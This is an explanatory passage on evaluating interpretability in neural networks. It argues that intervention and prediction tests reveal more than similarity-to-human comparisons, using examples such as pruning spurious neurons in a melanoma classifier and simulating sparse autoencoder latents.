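Prediction shows what a feature responds to, but not how the network uses it. Finding that out requires changing the feature's activity and observing the effect. If a latent stands for cats, suppressing it should make the model worse at questions about cats without affecting its answers about cars. Suppressing an equally active latent with a different label should not have the same effect.

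Dreyer and colleagues studied a network that classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or something else. Their method labelled some neurons as responding to rulers, plasters or red skin, which should not affect the diagnosis. They removed these neurons, 40 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer. If the labels captured what the network used, removing the neurons should have made it ignore rulers, plasters and red skin.

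Pruning made the network only slightly less sensitive to rulers, plasters and red tints. When Dreyer and colleagues added a red tint to photographs without melanoma, the pruned network's accuracy still fell by more than 20%. Retraining the network on images with these added at random worked much better.

The labels may still have been correct, because other neurons could also carry information about red skin. But someone who relied on the labels would have wrongly expected the problem to be fixed. Neither a similarity test nor a prediction test would have revealed this.

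A stricter test is to replace a latent's real activations with the values that a person or another model predicts from its description, then check whether the network still works as well. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results. So a description that seems to fit a latent can leave out much of what it contributes to the network's performance.

Interventions can also mislead. A detector for the word "pet" could pass a steering test for cats, and a very large change to a feature's activation can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the feature's label. The most convincing evidence that a feature is interpretable would therefore include both predictions on new inputs and interventions with suitable controls.

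### Is a human-like ordering necessary?

The main argument for similarity tests is that they take little work. Human ratings already exist for thousands of word pairs, so a researcher only has to compute the model's scores. By comparison, Paulo and Belrose tested 105 latents by hand, out of roughly 32,000 in each of four sparse autoencoders. A similarity test can also quickly expose a faulty method, such as one that places cat closer to daffodil than to dog.

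This makes similarity a useful first check, but a model can be interpretable without a human-like ordering of similarities. A network with one neuron for each concept, where the cat neuron responds only to cats and the dog neuron only to dogs, would be easy to understand. Yet the overlap and cosine would both be zero for every pair of concepts, so there would be no ordering to compare with people's. Conversely, the rotated model has perfect similarities but meaningless neurons. A human-like ordering is necessary only for the second step of the argument, the claim that a model organises concepts as people do.

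A model can also group concepts in a useful way that people don't. A network for sorting waste might put a crisp packet close to a foil balloon and far from a paper bag, because the first two contain plastic film coated with metal. People would probably pair the packet with the bag. The network would then score lower on agreement with people, even though a latent for metallised plastic would be useful and easy to explain.

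Of the six vision networks, DINOv2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy (84%) despite its low coarse agreement. It also had the lowest localisation score, so it is not an example of a network with unfamiliar but clear features. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well partly because they develop features that people can't easily understand.

A difference from people is sometimes a weakness in the model. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but misses what cars have in common with aeroplanes, which are also large metal vehicles. Its researchers found that organising vision models more like people made the models more robust and better at generalising. Measuring similarity is therefore useful even to someone who has no interest in individual features.

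A low correlation with human ratings can mean that the method picked the wrong neurons, that the model's concepts are confused, or that the model groups things by a different but sensible principle. Prediction tests on the concepts with the largest disagreements can help distinguish these explanations. If people can learn from examples when the waste-sorting latent will respond, its unusual similarities do not show that it is uninterpretable.
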